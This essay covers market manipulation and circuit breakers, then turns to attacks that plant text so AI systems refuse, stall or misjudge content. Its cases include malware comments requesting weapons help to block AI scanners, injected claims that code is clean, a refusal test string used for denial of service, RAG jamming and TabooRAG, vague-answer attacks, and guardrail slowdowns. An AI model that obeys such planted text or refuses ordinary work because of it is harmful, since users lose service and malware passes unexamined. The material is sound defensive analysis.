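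The regulator has also dropped cases. By May 2025 it had closed half of its open enforcement matters, several hundred in all, according to Paul, Weiss' *CFTC Enforcement 2025 Year in Review*. Its leaders said this would free staff to pursue fraud and manipulation, which could mean more spoofing cases. But in December 2025 it permanently dropped a spoofing suit against the energy trading firm Logista and its chief executive, according to A&O Shearman's *CFTC Agrees To Dismiss With Prejudice Spoofing Action Against Energy Trading Firm*.

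Spoofers can still face severe penalties. *Hedge fund founder faces five years in prison for extensive market spoofing* (Appel, June 2026) reported on a criminal case in the United States. In Britain, the Upper Tribunal upheld bans and fines in July 2025 for three traders who had spoofed Italian government bond futures, according to Patomak's *Spoofing Enforcement Cases and Steps to Protect Your Firm*. The threat of prison probably deters spoofers more than a $200,000 penalty, which a successful spoofer could treat as a business expense.

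### The Norwegian day traders

The argument that failed for Swift Trade succeeded in Norway, where two day traders had used real trades to exploit a trading program. Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case* identifies them as Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby. They didn't know each other, but both noticed the same flaw in a program that the brokerage Timber Hill ran on the Oslo exchange. The program was a market maker, which means it offered to buy and sell the same shares all day and earned the difference between its two prices. It raised both prices by a step after anyone bought from it, whether they bought one share or all the shares on offer, and lowered both after anyone sold to it.

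The trading had three phases, which Norges Høyesterett's *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012), the judgment of Norway's Supreme Court, describes in detail. A trader first bought a large block of shares, then made several tiny purchases to drive up the program's prices, and finally sold everything back to it. Here is an invented example in which each trade moves the program's prices by 0.5:

| Phase | Trade | Program then buys at | Program then sells at |
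|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 99 | 100 |
| 1 | Buy 1,000 shares at 100 | 99.5 | 100.5 |
| 2 | Buy 10 shares five times, at 100.5 up to 102.5 | 102 | 103 |
| 3 | Sell 1,000 shares at 102 | 101.5 | 102.5 |
| 3 | Sell the other 50 shares at 101.5 | 101 | 102 |

The trader makes 2,000, all of it on the first block. As the stop-hunting example showed, pushing a price up and back down gains nothing in a market where each share traded moves the price equally. Timber Hill's program did not move the price equally for each share. In the table, 50 shares bought in small pieces move the price five times as far as 1,000 shares bought together.

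The two men also did this in reverse, selling first and buying back at a lower price. A sequence usually took a few minutes, and they chose thinly traded shares so that other people's orders wouldn't interfere. For the period from November 2007 to March 2008, prosecutors charged one man with 42 instances and the other with 30. Their gross gains were 243,000 and 156,442 Norwegian kroner, or just over 5,000 kroner per instance, though they sometimes lost money.

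A district court convicted the men in 2010 and gave them suspended prison sentences of 120 and 90 days. An appeal court acquitted them, and prosecutors took the case to the Supreme Court. The prosecutors argued that the purchases had signalled false interest in the shares, because the men wanted to move the price, not own the shares, and that this had disturbed the way the market sets prices. The defence replied that the men had given no false information and lacked the money to dominate the market. It also argued that they had helped the market by removing an inefficient participant.

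All five judges agreed that the conduct fell within the wording of the law against market manipulation, because the small purchases gave misleading signals about demand and produced artificial prices. It did not matter that the trades were real and could lose money. The court still upheld the acquittal in May 2012, by three votes to two.

The majority relied on a principle in Norwegian law that lets a court acquit when a statute's wording covers more than lawmakers meant to punish. The manipulation law is so broad that it could cover an investor who splits a large purchase into small orders to hide its size, which everyone regards as legitimate. The majority noted that the traders had acted openly and done little harm, and that market professionals generally accepted their conduct. Timber Hill had also corrected its program. The owner of a trading program can choose to accept occasional losses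 to people who work out how it behaves, if preventing those losses would cost more. The majority was reluctant to make it a crime for other investors to adapt to such a program. It still reached its conclusion "with doubt", because the men had clearly meant to manipulate the price and had no worthier purpose.

The two dissenting judges thought it decisive that the men had created artificial prices only to profit from them. If the men had wanted to expose a flaw, they could have told the regulator, but they exploited it for months. A human trader would soon have noticed the losses and stopped, but the program could not correct itself. The dissenters also doubted that only Timber Hill had suffered. An executive at the bank DnB NOR had contacted the exchange several times because swings in one of the shares were affecting the bank's products. On 14 March 2008, trading in another of the shares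 became so volatile that the exchange's head of surveillance halted it, which is hard to reconcile with the majority's view that the harm was slight.

The two traders took a risk that Swift Trade avoided, because every purchase could leave them holding shares at a bad price. Timber Hill had also offered to trade at each price they paid, whereas someone who places a spoofed order hopes nobody accepts it. But real trades can still be illegal, as Phillips's conviction shows. The tiny purchases in Norway would probably have failed the test that the US court applied to his trades, because the purchases served only to move the program's prices.

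### Halts, price limits and auctions

Surveillance staff in Oslo decided for themselves when to halt trading. Most circuit breakers act automatically, and they differ in how much trading they still allow:

- A trading halt, such as the US market-wide breaker, stops all trades for a time.
- A price limit allows trading to continue, but only at prices within a set range. China's main exchanges, for instance, have long limited most shares to a 10% move in either direction each day. If everyone wants to sell at the lower limit, trading largely stops anyway.
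- A volatility interruption replaces ordinary trading with a short auction. Traders submit and change orders for a few minutes, and the exchange then matches them at a single price.

European exchanges generally use auctions (Zimmermann, *Price Discovery in European Volatility Interruptions*). An auction starts when the next trade would fall outside a price band around the last trade price, the last auction price or both. It lasts 2 to 15 minutes depending on the exchange, sometimes with a random extension. Some exchanges, such as Madrid, publish the width of the band, but Frankfurt keeps it secret.

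A halt gives people time to think, but it also prevents them from learning what others would pay. Zimmermann cites a study of US halts that found prices were 50% to 115% more volatile after a halt than in comparable periods without one, though the news that caused the halts may partly explain this. An auction lets traders see a provisional price while they wait. Zimmermann examined 1,817 interruptions in large German shares between 2009 and early 2012 and found that the auctions resolved an average of 36% of the uncertainty about the price. Scheduled midday auctions did about as well, so most of the benefit seems to come from holding an auction at all. The shares were among Germany's most heavily traded, and market makers had to take part, so auctions may work less well for small companies.

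### Why traders may rush towards a limit

A known threshold can change how people trade before the price reaches it. Suppose an investor has to sell shares today. Selling everything immediately would cost 0.5% in worse prices, while getting caught in a halt would cost 5%, so the investor should sell immediately if the chance of a halt is above 10%. When the market is down 3%, the chance may be only 2%, so the investor waits. When the market is down 6%, the chance may be 15%, so the investor sells, along with many others in the same position. Their sales bring the halt closer, which gives other investors a reason to sell too. Economists call this the magnet effect.

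In Avanidhar Subrahmanyam's model in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Journal of Finance, 1994), traders who fear a halt trade earlier, even though they would do better to spread their trades out. When the price is already close to the limit, this makes prices more volatile and a halt more likely.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Journal of Finance, 2024), by Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing, reaches a similar result in a different way. In their model, optimistic investors borrow to buy shares from pessimistic ones. A halt would prevent the optimists from reducing their debts if bad news arrived, so they sell as the price nears the threshold. The pessimists have to buy those shares, and will do so only at a price they consider low enough. The breaker therefore lowers prices and raises volatility before any halt, which makes the price more likely to reach the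 threshold.

### China's four-day circuit breaker

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 4 January 2016, the first trading day of the year. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day.

The breaker fired on its first day, when the index was down 5% shortly after 1 p.m. After trading resumed, the index took about six minutes to reach a 7% loss. On 7 January the first halt came less than 15 minutes after the market opened. When trading resumed, the index fell to the second threshold in roughly two minutes, and trading ended for the day by 10 a.m. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening. A spokesman said the breaker had not been the main cause of the fall but had produced a magnet effect and done more harm than good.

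The design made a rush to sell likely. The two thresholds were only 2 percentage points apart, compared with 6 in the United States, so anyone still holding shares after the first halt had good reason to fear the second. The first threshold was also low for such a volatile market, since the index had fallen by more than 5% on several days in summer 2015.

However, investors had other reasons to sell that week, because the currency was weakening and a ban on share sales by large shareholders was about to expire. The index also kept falling without the breaker, losing about 5% on 11 January and 6% on 26 January. China's experience is good evidence that people hurried to sell in the minutes after each halt, but much weaker evidence that the breaker caused the falls that led to the first halts.

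### How strong is the evidence for a magnet effect?

A magnet effect is hard to measure because prices that reach a limit were usually moving fast already. If a researcher looks only at days when the market fell 7%, the fall will tend to look steep just before 7% whether or not a breaker exists. A fair test has to compare the approach to a limit with how prices would have moved without one.

Some of the best evidence for the magnet effect comes from Taiwan, where David Cho, Jeffrey Russell, George Tiao and Ruey Tsay studied minute-by-minute share prices under a 7% daily limit. In *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Journal of Empirical Finance, 2003), they allowed for prices' usual tendency to keep moving in the same direction and still found that prices accelerated towards the upper limit, but they found only weak evidence of this for the lower limit. This counts somewhat against the idea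 that investors mainly fear being trapped in a falling market, though buyers can also fear missing a rise.

In *On the Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (European Financial Management, 2007), however, David Abad and Roberto Pascual found no sign that traders brought their trades forward in Spain, where reaching a limit starts a short auction. These results are compatible if the effect depends on how long a limit can keep people from trading, since a trader in Taiwan might be unable to trade until the next day, while the wait in Spain was a few minutes.

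US evidence for a magnet effect is mixed. On 27 October 1997 the Dow Jones index fell 350 points, which triggered a half-hour halt. After trading resumed, it fell another 200 points in less than half an hour, which closed the market for the day. But on 16 March 2020, the S&P 500 never reached its second threshold after the first halt, though it ended the day down 12%, only 1 percentage point short. A second halt that day would have lasted only 15 minutes, whereas the second halt in 1997 and both of China's second halts ended trading for the day. The opening falls of March 2020 are weak evidence either way, because on three of the four days with halts the index hit the first threshold within minutes of opening, before traders had much time to react to it approaching.

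The effect therefore seems to occur under some circuit-breaker rules but not all. It is most plausible when the threshold is public and close to the current price, and when reaching it triggers a long wait.

### Accidental and deliberate triggering

A magnet effect can cause a halt even if nobody wants one, because each investor sells to avoid being trapped and their combined sales set off the breaker. A trader has reason to set off a breaker on purpose only if they gain from the halt itself or from how other people respond to it. The two Norwegian traders helped cause a halt in Oslo, but it only interrupted their own trading.

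A person could profit from a market-wide halt by betting in advance that prices will fall in a related market that stays open, since frightened investors might sell there instead. But the attacker would first have to move a whole index by several percent to trigger the halt. The selling that closed China's markets twice in January 2016 could have happened without an attacker, because so many investors had reasons to sell.

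Limits on single shares are much cheaper to reach, and there is evidence that large investors exploit them. Ting Chen, Zhenyu Gao, Jibao He, Wenxi Jiang and Wei Xiong studied account records from the Shenzhen exchange in *Daily Price Limits and Destructive Market Behavior* (Journal of Econometrics, 2019). Large investors tended to buy shares on days when the price reached the 10% upper limit and sell them the next day. The more they bought, the more the price tended to fall back in the long run. Reaching the limit attracts attention and can leave would-be buyers waiting until the next morning, when the large investors can sell to them. The records show who profited, but not whether a particular investor pushed the price up to the limit or joined a rise already under way.

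## Planted text that makes an AI safeguard refuse

Prompt injection requires only the ability to write in a file, web page or shared database that someone else's AI system reads, whereas pushing a share to its price limit takes money. An attacker who knows roughly what triggers the system's safety rules can plant text there that causes a refusal, meaning the system declines the task or stops partway through.

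Suppose a company uses a language model to check outside code for malicious behavior before its programmers install it. The company's software sends the model a file with instructions to check it. The attacker who wrote the file has put a request for help with a weapon in a comment, which the computer ignores when it runs the code. The model receives the instructions and the file as one text and cannot reliably tell which parts come from its user. The weapons request triggers a safety rule, and the model refuses to check the file. If the company's software is fail-open, meaning that it accepts files when the check fails, the malicious code goes through unexamined.

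The attacker has set off one trigger to avoid another. The weapons rule produces a false positive, because nobody at the company wants a weapon, and that causes a false negative in the malware check.

When an AI system's job is to answer questions, a refusal may be all the attacker wants. For example, a restaurant owner could plant text that stops an assistant from answering questions about the restaurant's hygiene. The people asking would probably not suspect anything, since AI systems often decline to answer.

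### Malware written to make scanners refuse

Shai-Hulud is a worm, or self-spreading program, that hides in packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. In June 2026, a researcher at the software company JFrog described a new sample in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026). The malicious code was ordinary and ran as soon as someone installed the package. The attackers had put a passage about classified weapons documents above it, which contained no instruction to call the code "safe".

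Cohen gave the file to several models in the ways people normally use them. Claude refused every time, whether Cohen used the chatbot, the API (the interface other programs use to call a model) or the programming agent Claude Code. Gemini refused over the API, but its chatbot recognised the malware. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a locally run copy of Qwen read the whole file and reported both the planted text and the malicious code.

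In the blocked cases, Cohen saw the model start to describe the suspicious code before a guardrail deleted the unfinished answer. Cohen concluded that the result depended on whether a guardrail screened the analysis, not on how capable the model was. Gemini's two results support this. But ChatGPT presumably has safeguards against weapons requests too, so the threshold a company chooses may matter as much as whether it has a guardrail. Cohen tested only one file and expected the results to change as companies adjusted their products.

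*GuardBreaker*, an article from the security firm ESET, describes similar text in malicious packages on PyPI, the main public library of Python code. The packages belong to a campaign that another firm, StepSecurity, calls Hades. A third firm, Socket, found invented system instructions and material that would violate AI safety policies, placed ahead of the malicious code. StepSecurity found a passage telling any AI model to ignore the malicious code and report the package as clean. The attackers therefore seem to have tried both to stop AI scanners from answering and to make them answer wrongly.

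GuardBreaker is ESET's name for a trick in a script that hackers used against a target in Ukraine. One of the script's comments asks for help making a nuclear weapon. The script downloads a program called MATCHBOIL, which only the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 is known to use. Markovic (2026) reported at the end of August, in *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, that the group usually targets the transport and energy sectors and has passed victims on to Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence.

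The comment is good evidence of intent because it does nothing when the script runs, and its only apparent purpose is to affect an AI system that reads the code. In other attacks, UAC-0099's malware checked for common analysis tools, so the group evidently thinks about how defenders study its programs.

There is much less evidence that this tactic succeeds. Cohen showed that some models refuse to analyse the Shai-Hulud file, but did not identify a company whose scanner let the worm in for that reason. ESET describes the nuclear comment as an attempt, and neither its article nor Markovic names a scanner that the comment stopped.

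A refusal changes the outcome only if the victim uses an AI scanner, the scanner refuses, the software around it treats the refusal as a pass, and every other check misses the malware. If each of these independently had an even chance, the planted text would make the difference in one attack out of sixteen. It could still be worthwhile, because adding a comment takes almost no effort.

Other checks had a good chance of catching the Shai-Hulud package. Cohen lists three warning signs that could be detected without AI. The package ran code on installation although it supposedly contained only type definitions, it executed a long disguised string, and it depended on a tool it had no reason to need. Juraj Janosik, who leads ESET's work on AI, told Markovic that such additional layers may be cheaper and more reliable than complex AI models. ESET has an interest in saying this because it sells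 layered security products, but the Shai-Hulud case supports his point.

### Text that asks for a clean verdict

Telling a scanner that a file is harmless is a different attack from making it refuse. Researchers have better measurements of how attackers use text to influence AI analysis in general. In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, Fetterman (2026) examined such text in 84 malware samples collected from January 2025 to July 2026 by Talos, Cisco's security research group.

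The earliest, FRUITSHELL, is a short script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. A comment at the top tells AI models that they needn't analyse the file because it only generates prime numbers, though it contains no code that does so. Over the next 15 months Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts from at least four attackers, who had apparently copied it.

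In Talos's tests, the best techniques steered the analysis in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. That figure is a poor guide to how often refusal triggers work, because Talos defines this kind of malware by its embedded instructions to AI systems, whereas the nuclear comment gives the scanner no instructions about the file. The average technique presumably did worse, and a run that goes the attacker's way may not lead to an infection, since the victim may have other defences.

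The 84 samples belong to four malware families, so they represent far fewer than 84 separate inventions. They also don't show how common the technique is. Talos finds candidates by searching the text and other data that analysts have extracted from suspicious files. Fetterman's earlier *Introducing CAIRN* (2026) describes a search with up to 24 filters, one of which looks for text addressed to AI analysis systems. A search like that could easily miss a plain request for help with a weapon.

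The attacker can't encrypt the planted text, because the scanner's model has to be able to read it. Fetterman concludes that defenders can always detect it. That is true in principle, but defenders have to know what to look for. They can easily search for a comment that several attackers have copied word for word, but an attacker can bring up a forbidden subject in endless ways.

The two methods also exploit different weaknesses. Getting a scanner to declare malware clean depends on the model accepting a claim or following an instruction from an untrusted source, and developers can train models to resist both. The nuclear comment, if it works, triggers the model's own safety rules against discussing weapons. Training the model to ignore instructions in files would not necessarily help, because the comment doesn't depend on the model following an instruction.

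### Anthropic's test string

Guardrails sometimes cut off Claude's answer partway through, leaving the program that called it with incomplete text and no explanation. Developers need to check that their software handles this. Anthropic published a fixed string that always caused a refusal, so that developers could run this check without writing a forbidden request each time.

The string was a highly predictable trigger, since anyone could look it up and it had nothing to do with harmful content. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains how this made it useful for denial of service, an attack that makes a system unavailable to its rightful users. An attacker only had to get the string into something Claude would read, such as a support ticket, an error log or a shared chat.

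Many applications resend the whole conversation to the model with each new message, so one copy of the string could block every later request until someone deleted it. Customers could also plant the string in their own sessions to stop a Claude-based compliance check from examining them.

Frichette considers this a risk in how developers connect Claude to untrusted material, not a vulnerability in Claude itself. The string did exactly what Anthropic's documentation said, but a stranger's web page could trigger it. Anthropic could have reduced the risk by making the string work only when it came from the developer.

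Some people used the string to keep Claude off their websites. The blogger Aphyr, who was receiving a lot of AI-written spam, added it to every page of the blog. When Aphyr then asked Claude about a page, the chat stopped with a notice that safety filters had flagged it. This did not always work, because Claude often used a stored copy of a page instead of fetching the current one, and the string seemed to work only in certain parts of a page. A site owner has more right to do this than a hacker, but the string may also stop the chats of people who had nothing to do with the spam.

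Someone also placed the string on the Wikipedia talk page of tom, an AI agent that runs on Claude. *The Refusal String Attack*, by clawtom, is the agent's own account of what happened. Each time a scheduled task fetched the talk page, the session ended without an error message. The logs showed violations of Anthropic's usage policy, which suggested that the agent was misbehaving, so its operators took it off Wikipedia work. This didn't help, probably because the string was already in the saved history from earlier runs. The operators took twelve hours to find the cause, then cleared the history and had the software replace the string before it reached the model.

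An AI system's description of its own failure may be unreliable, but this one fits what Frichette and Aphyr observed. The visitor planted the string with one edit to a page that anyone can edit, and also left a remark about testing "the claude killswitch", so the act was almost certainly deliberate.

Frichette reports that as of May 2026 Anthropic had patched the behaviour and the string no longer worked. This ended the easiest and most reliable version of the attack. But text on a forbidden subject could still cause a refusal, as the Shai-Hulud file did in Cohen's tests the following month.

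### Making a guardrail block every request

In an early experiment on deliberate false positives, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025) tried to make a safeguard reject everything a user asked. Their paper, *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, assumes that an attacker can alter the user's prompt template, the fixed text that an application adds to every request. The attacker could do this by exploiting a flaw in the application or by tricking the user into installing a bad template.

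The results depended heavily on the target and on what the attacker knew about it. When the attacker could inspect Llama Guard 3, a screening model whose inner workings are public, adding strings of about 30 characters blocked over 97% of harmless requests. When the attacker could only send requests and read the replies, the best rate was about 87%. The same approach blocked under 16% of requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o, and strings prepared on Llama Guard 3 blocked only 0.7% of requests to GPT-4o.

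Zhang, Xiong and Mao suggest that GPT-4o resisted the attack because it reasons better and so attends less to strings that make little sense. That is a guess, but something about the model must have mattered, because the attacker had no more access to Llama Guard 3 in the second test than to GPT-4o.

Two existing defences lowered the attack's success rate, but not below 40%. They also made the guardrails nearly useless, because the defended guardrails caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and rejected over 10% of harmless ones when there was no attack.

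This attack has limited practical importance. The models are old, and someone who can rewrite a user's configuration files can do worse things than cause refusals.

### Planting one document to block one question

An attacker needs much less access when an AI assistant looks things up. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection for the documents most relevant to a question and gives a few of them, often five, to a language model, which writes the answer. If the collection includes reviews, forum posts or wiki pages, strangers can add to it.

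Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, showed that adding a single document could stop a RAG system from answering a chosen question, even when most of the other documents it retrieved were genuine. They call this jamming. The attacker needs to know the question's exact wording, ask it many times and keep editing the planted document based on the responses, but does not need to know which model the system uses. The system retrieved the planted documents for over 97% of the questions they targeted and never for unrelated ones, so an attacker could block one question without affecting the others.

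Models that scored higher on existing safety tests were more vulnerable to jamming. This is only a correlation and doesn't show why any particular model refused, but it makes sense, because a model that more readily declines unsafe questions gives an attacker more ways to make a harmless question look unsafe.

This version of the attack works less well on newer models. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, repeated it on questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. The attack blocked answers to 63.7% of the questions on Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, but only 21.5% on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. A filter that screened new documents for prompt injection cut these rates to 5.8% and 5.0%, because the planted text looks so unnatural.

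Li and colleagues then built a stronger attack, called TabooRAG, which needs no contact with the target. The attacker prepares the document on a surrogate model, an accessible model that stands in for the target, and then adds it to the target's collection. The document relies on invented risks around the subject of the question rather than on instructions. For example, it may claim that a court order forbids disclosing the answer, so that answering appears to break a rule.

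In tests of nine models on 200 questions from each of three collections, TabooRAG blocked between 46.0% and 94.5% of the questions that a model could otherwise answer, depending on the model and the collection. With the filter in place, it still blocked 62.1% on average, compared with 37.1% for the best of five older methods in each test.

TabooRAG also needs far fewer calls to a language model than jamming does, about nine to prepare a document compared with roughly 3,900. But each document targets a single question, so suppressing a whole subject could take many documents.

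### Shared refusal criteria

The planted documents worked on models that the attacker had never tried them on. Li and colleagues attribute this to what they call alignment homogeneity, which means that different companies train their models to refuse for similar reasons. They tested it by preparing documents on each of the nine models and trying them on all nine. These are some of the results for Natural Questions, as the share of questions blocked:

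| Surrogate model | Llama-3-8B as target | Gemma-3-12B as target | DeepSeek-V3.2 as target | GPT-5.2 as target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77.6% | 70.1% | 85.2% | 83.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 59.2% | 54.0% | 63.1% | 61.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 61.6% | 63.8% | 81.2% | 76.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.7% | 54.7% | 65.1% | 90.7% |

Models' criteria for refusing seem to overlap, because a document does not always work best on the model used to prepare it. Documents prepared on Gemma-3-12B blocked that model 54.0% of the time, while those prepared on Llama-3-8B blocked it 70.1% of the time. GPT-5.2's criteria are somewhat distinct, since documents prepared on it blocked 90.7% of its own answers but only 53% to 68% of answers from the other eight models.

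The strings that barely affected GPT-4o made little sense and probably exploited quirks of Llama Guard 3 that GPT-4o did not share. The TabooRAG documents, by contrast, describe risks that any safety-trained model has learned to recognise. This suggests that attacks that exploit the meaning of a safety rule transfer better than attacks that exploit how one model applies it, though the two experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

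The documents may also work partly because they are convincing, since a careful person who read about a court order might decline to answer too. But an older method called AuthChain, which relies on fabricated evidence and signs of authority, blocked only 26.1% of the Natural Questions on GPT-5.2, while TabooRAG blocked 76.3%. The invented risks therefore seem to make TabooRAG much more effective.

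The 83.3% in the table's top row is a slightly misleading measure of what someone could do with a small model, because the small model only tested the documents and GPT-5.2 wrote them. When Li and colleagues had five weaker models write the documents from scratch, the documents stopped GPT-5.2 from answering between 41.7% and 65.7% of the questions. Li and colleagues also counted any failure to answer as a success, so some of the responses they counted may have been admissions of ignorance rather than safety refusals.

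Backup models help less when they share the first model's criteria for refusing. Suppose a planted document blocks each of three models on 70% of questions. If the models failed independently, 34% of questions would go unanswered by all three. If they always failed on the same questions, 70% would go unanswered, the same as with one model. Real systems presumably fall between these two cases.

Most of the defences that Li and colleagues tried on GPT-5.2 made little difference:

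| Defence | Natural Questions blocked | MS MARCO blocked | HotpotQA blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | 68.5% | 94.5% |
| Rewording the question before searching | 74.1% | 43.8% | 95.4% |
| Screening retrieved documents for planted instructions | 76.9% | 71.2% | 83.1% |
| Checking each refusal a second time | 75.9% | 66.0% | 93.8% |
| Screening new documents for fake news | 53.7% | 67.3% | 76.9% |

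The second check failed because the planted document's reason for refusing still looked plausible when read again. Screening documents for instructions sometimes made matters worse, perhaps because it removed genuine documents and left the planted one in place.

Better search didn't reliably help either. On the Natural Questions dataset, GPT-5.2's system retrieved the planted document for 82.4% of questions and failed to answer 76.3% of all questions. If the document caused all of those failures, it blocked about 93% of the questions for which the system retrieved it. The attack therefore depends mostly on whether the system retrieves the document. A more thorough search can make this more likely because the document looks highly relevant. In one such setup, the share of blocked questions rose to 89.8%.

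All of these tests used public question sets on systems the researchers had built themselves. A company that controls who can add documents or checks where they come from would be harder to attack.

### Vague answers in place of refusals

A system that suddenly refuses many questions warns its operators that something is wrong. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, tested an attack called DEJA that avoids this warning by making the model give fluent but useless answers. For example, when asked about the origin of the song "Hotel California", the model discusses the song at length but says that the sources conflict and never commits to an answer. DEJA exploits the caution that developers train into models for uncertain cases. This is a looser kind of trigger than a refusal because no safety rule has to activate.

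The attacker can add one document per question and see the system's answers, but knows nothing about its inner workings. In every test on three small open models, DEJA led to vague answers on more than 79% of questions and open refusals on fewer than 15%. On a collection of financial questions, over 94% of answers were vague. Rewording the questions or giving the model more documents to read did little to stop the attack.

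Limitations in the tests make these figures somewhat less reliable. The main tests used only 100 questions from each collection and models from 2023, though smaller trials used newer commercial models. The attack also searched for documents using the same kind of usefulness score that the researchers later used to measure success, which could make it look more effective than it is. The researchers did have people check some of the scores, and they tried other models as judges.

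The planted documents were hard to spot. A common test for manipulated text measures how unlikely its wording is according to a language model, since automated attacks often leave odd sequences of words. For general-knowledge questions, this test was hardly better than guessing at telling planted documents from genuine ones. For the financial questions, the planted documents looked more natural than the genuine ones.

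The vague answers also looked like ordinary caution. Standard safety classifiers counted almost none of them as refusals. Frichette recommends setting an alarm for a rise in refusals to detect the test string, but these answers would not set it off. Users would probably assume that the collection didn't contain the answer.

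## Halting agents through their guardrails and shutdown rules

When a guardrail has to approve every action, the agent waits for each decision. An attacker can therefore stop the agent by slowing the guardrail enough, even if it would have approved every action. The guardrail is also easy to reach because it reads the same untrusted material as the agent and runs before each action.

### Keeping a guardrail busy

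Zhou and colleagues tested this on reasoning guardrails, which write out an analysis before they decide. They planted text in material an agent would read during its task. The text looked like part of the guardrail's safety analysis, and the guardrail kept extending the analysis instead of finishing it. The attacker needs a place to plant the text and a surrogate model to prepare it on, but doesn't need access to the agent or its guardrail.

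The surrogate was TS-Guard-8B, a small public guardrail model. On that model and seven others, including models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the analysis was 13 to 63 times as long as for harmless text of the same size. (The paper's summary mentions eight models besides the surrogate, but in the detailed results the surrogate is one of the eight.) On Claude 3.5 Haiku, six older methods of slowing down language models lengthened the analysis by at most 20%, while the new method made it almost 28 times as long. Some of the older methods plant a difficult puzzle, which a guardrail inspects without trying to solve.

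Suppose an agent takes 30 actions and each check normally takes 2 seconds, so that checking costs 1 minute in total. If the time grows in proportion to the length of the analysis, and the planted text affects every check, checking now takes between 13 and 63 minutes. If the text affects only 10 of the 30 checks, it takes between 5 and 22 minutes. In general, for *n* actions, of which *m* are affected, a normal check of *c* seconds and a slowdown factor of *a*,

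checking time = *c* × (*n* − *m* + *a* × *m*).

The number of checks affected depends on where the text is planted. OpenHands is a programming agent whose own model rates the risk of each action. Once the agent reads a project's introductory README file, the contents stay in its history and affect every later check. Text planted there made the model reason about 26 times as long on average, compared with 5.5 times for text in a code comment. Zhou and colleagues estimate that the checks for a 15-action task would take over 59 minutes instead of 138 seconds, apparently by multiplying an average rather than timing a task. The file also remains in the project, where it can slow down other developers' agents.

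The longest delay occurred in a system of several agents that pass messages to each other, where one check took 12 minutes instead of about 5 seconds, or 148 times as long. An attacker couldn't count on a delay that long, because text planted in the same kind of message slowed checks by a factor of 8 on average. The effect also varied by subject. Across all the places where the researchers planted text, output increased an average of twelvefold for healthcare tasks but only 1.3-fold for legal ones.

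In one version of this system, four agents shared a guardrail that handled one check at a time. When one agent read the planted text, the others waited 113 to 146 seconds, and the system's output fell by 23%. Sharing a guardrail saves money, but it lets an attacker delay agents that never read the planted text.

### What a time limit does

The obvious defence is a time limit on each check, which caps the delay but leaves any check that reaches the limit without a verdict. The agent in the example loses at most 15 minutes with a 30-second limit, and at most two and a half minutes with a 5-second limit. If the planted text makes every check time out, a fail-open agent carries out all 30 actions unchecked, and a fail-closed agent carries out none.

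Zhou and colleagues gave a shopping agent ten tasks on a website they had built. It completed five without an attack, and four under attack with no time limit. With a 30-second limit, it completed six when the guardrail was fail-open and three when it was fail-closed. With only ten tasks, these differences are too small to mean much. In the fail-open test, the agent entered payment details and placed an order in 11 steps, while 10 checks timed out. In the fail-closed test, the guardrail blocked 34 of the agent's 55 actions.

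If a guardrail's limit fails open, an attacker can bypass the guardrail by delaying it. In the multi-agent tests, a guardrail that had used up its allowance passed malicious content that it would normally have blocked. If the limit fails closed, an attacker who only wants to stop the agent can do so by causing the same delay.

Whether an agent should stop (fail closed) or continue unchecked (fail open) when its guardrail fails depends on how much damage it can do. Suppose a stopped task costs $10 and a harmful action costs $10,000. Failing closed is cheaper if more than one in a thousand unchecked actions would be harmful. The share may well be lower during an ordinary outage, but it could be far higher during an attack, because the attacker chooses when the guardrail fails and can have a harmful action ready.

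Some systems fail open by accident. Olejnik notes in *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* that when a refusal ends an automated assessment early, the record can look like a normal completion. The software around the model has to treat such an assessment as incomplete.

A filter that looks for prompt injection also did little against Zhou and colleagues' planted text. It gave the text a score below 0.001, where 1 means a certain attack, because the text is fluent and resembles ordinary safety language. They argue that a more capable guardrail would make things worse because it would follow the planted structure more faithfully, but their results don't clearly support this. In the shopping test, the text slowed GPT-4o-mini almost 28-fold but DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, only 7-fold. None of the Anthropic, OpenAI or Google models they tested was its company's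 strongest, so it is unclear how the best current models would do.

ShieldAgent, a guardrail that checks each action on a desktop computer three times, resisted better. It uses a model trained to give brief verdicts, and planted text alone did not make it write at length. The researchers got 18 times the usual output only by also forcing the model to continue past its normal stopping point, which an attacker who can only plant text presumably can't do.

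An attacker can also halt an agent by making its guardrail block harmless actions. In the OpenHands tests, planted text led the model to rate ordinary programming steps as medium or high risk, whereas it rated none as high risk without that text. *WARD* (2026), a paper on protecting web agents, reports that even without an attacker, many guardrails mistake harmless web pages that contain instructions, such as tutorials and support pages, for attacks. Three such mistakes in a row would pause an agent that has Claude Code's limit on blocked actions.

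### Traffic cones and driverless cars

A driverless car is similarly fail-closed, since it stops when it can't tell whether it is safe to continue. In July 2023 a San Francisco protest group called Safe Street Rebel began placing traffic cones on the hoods of robotaxis run by Waymo and Cruise. With no driver to remove the cone, a car stayed where it was until someone else did.

Researchers have also made cars brake for things that were not there. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Ben Nassi and colleagues found that Tesla's driver-assistance system treated a pedestrian projected onto the road as real. A year earlier, Yulong Cao and colleagues had shown in simulations that false laser reflections could make a self-driving car brake hard or keep it waiting at a green light. These experiments are several years old, and a robotaxi that compares several kinds of sensor should be harder to fool.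 Stopping a car with a traffic cone doesn't take this kind of skill, and the cone is a real object that the sensors detect correctly.

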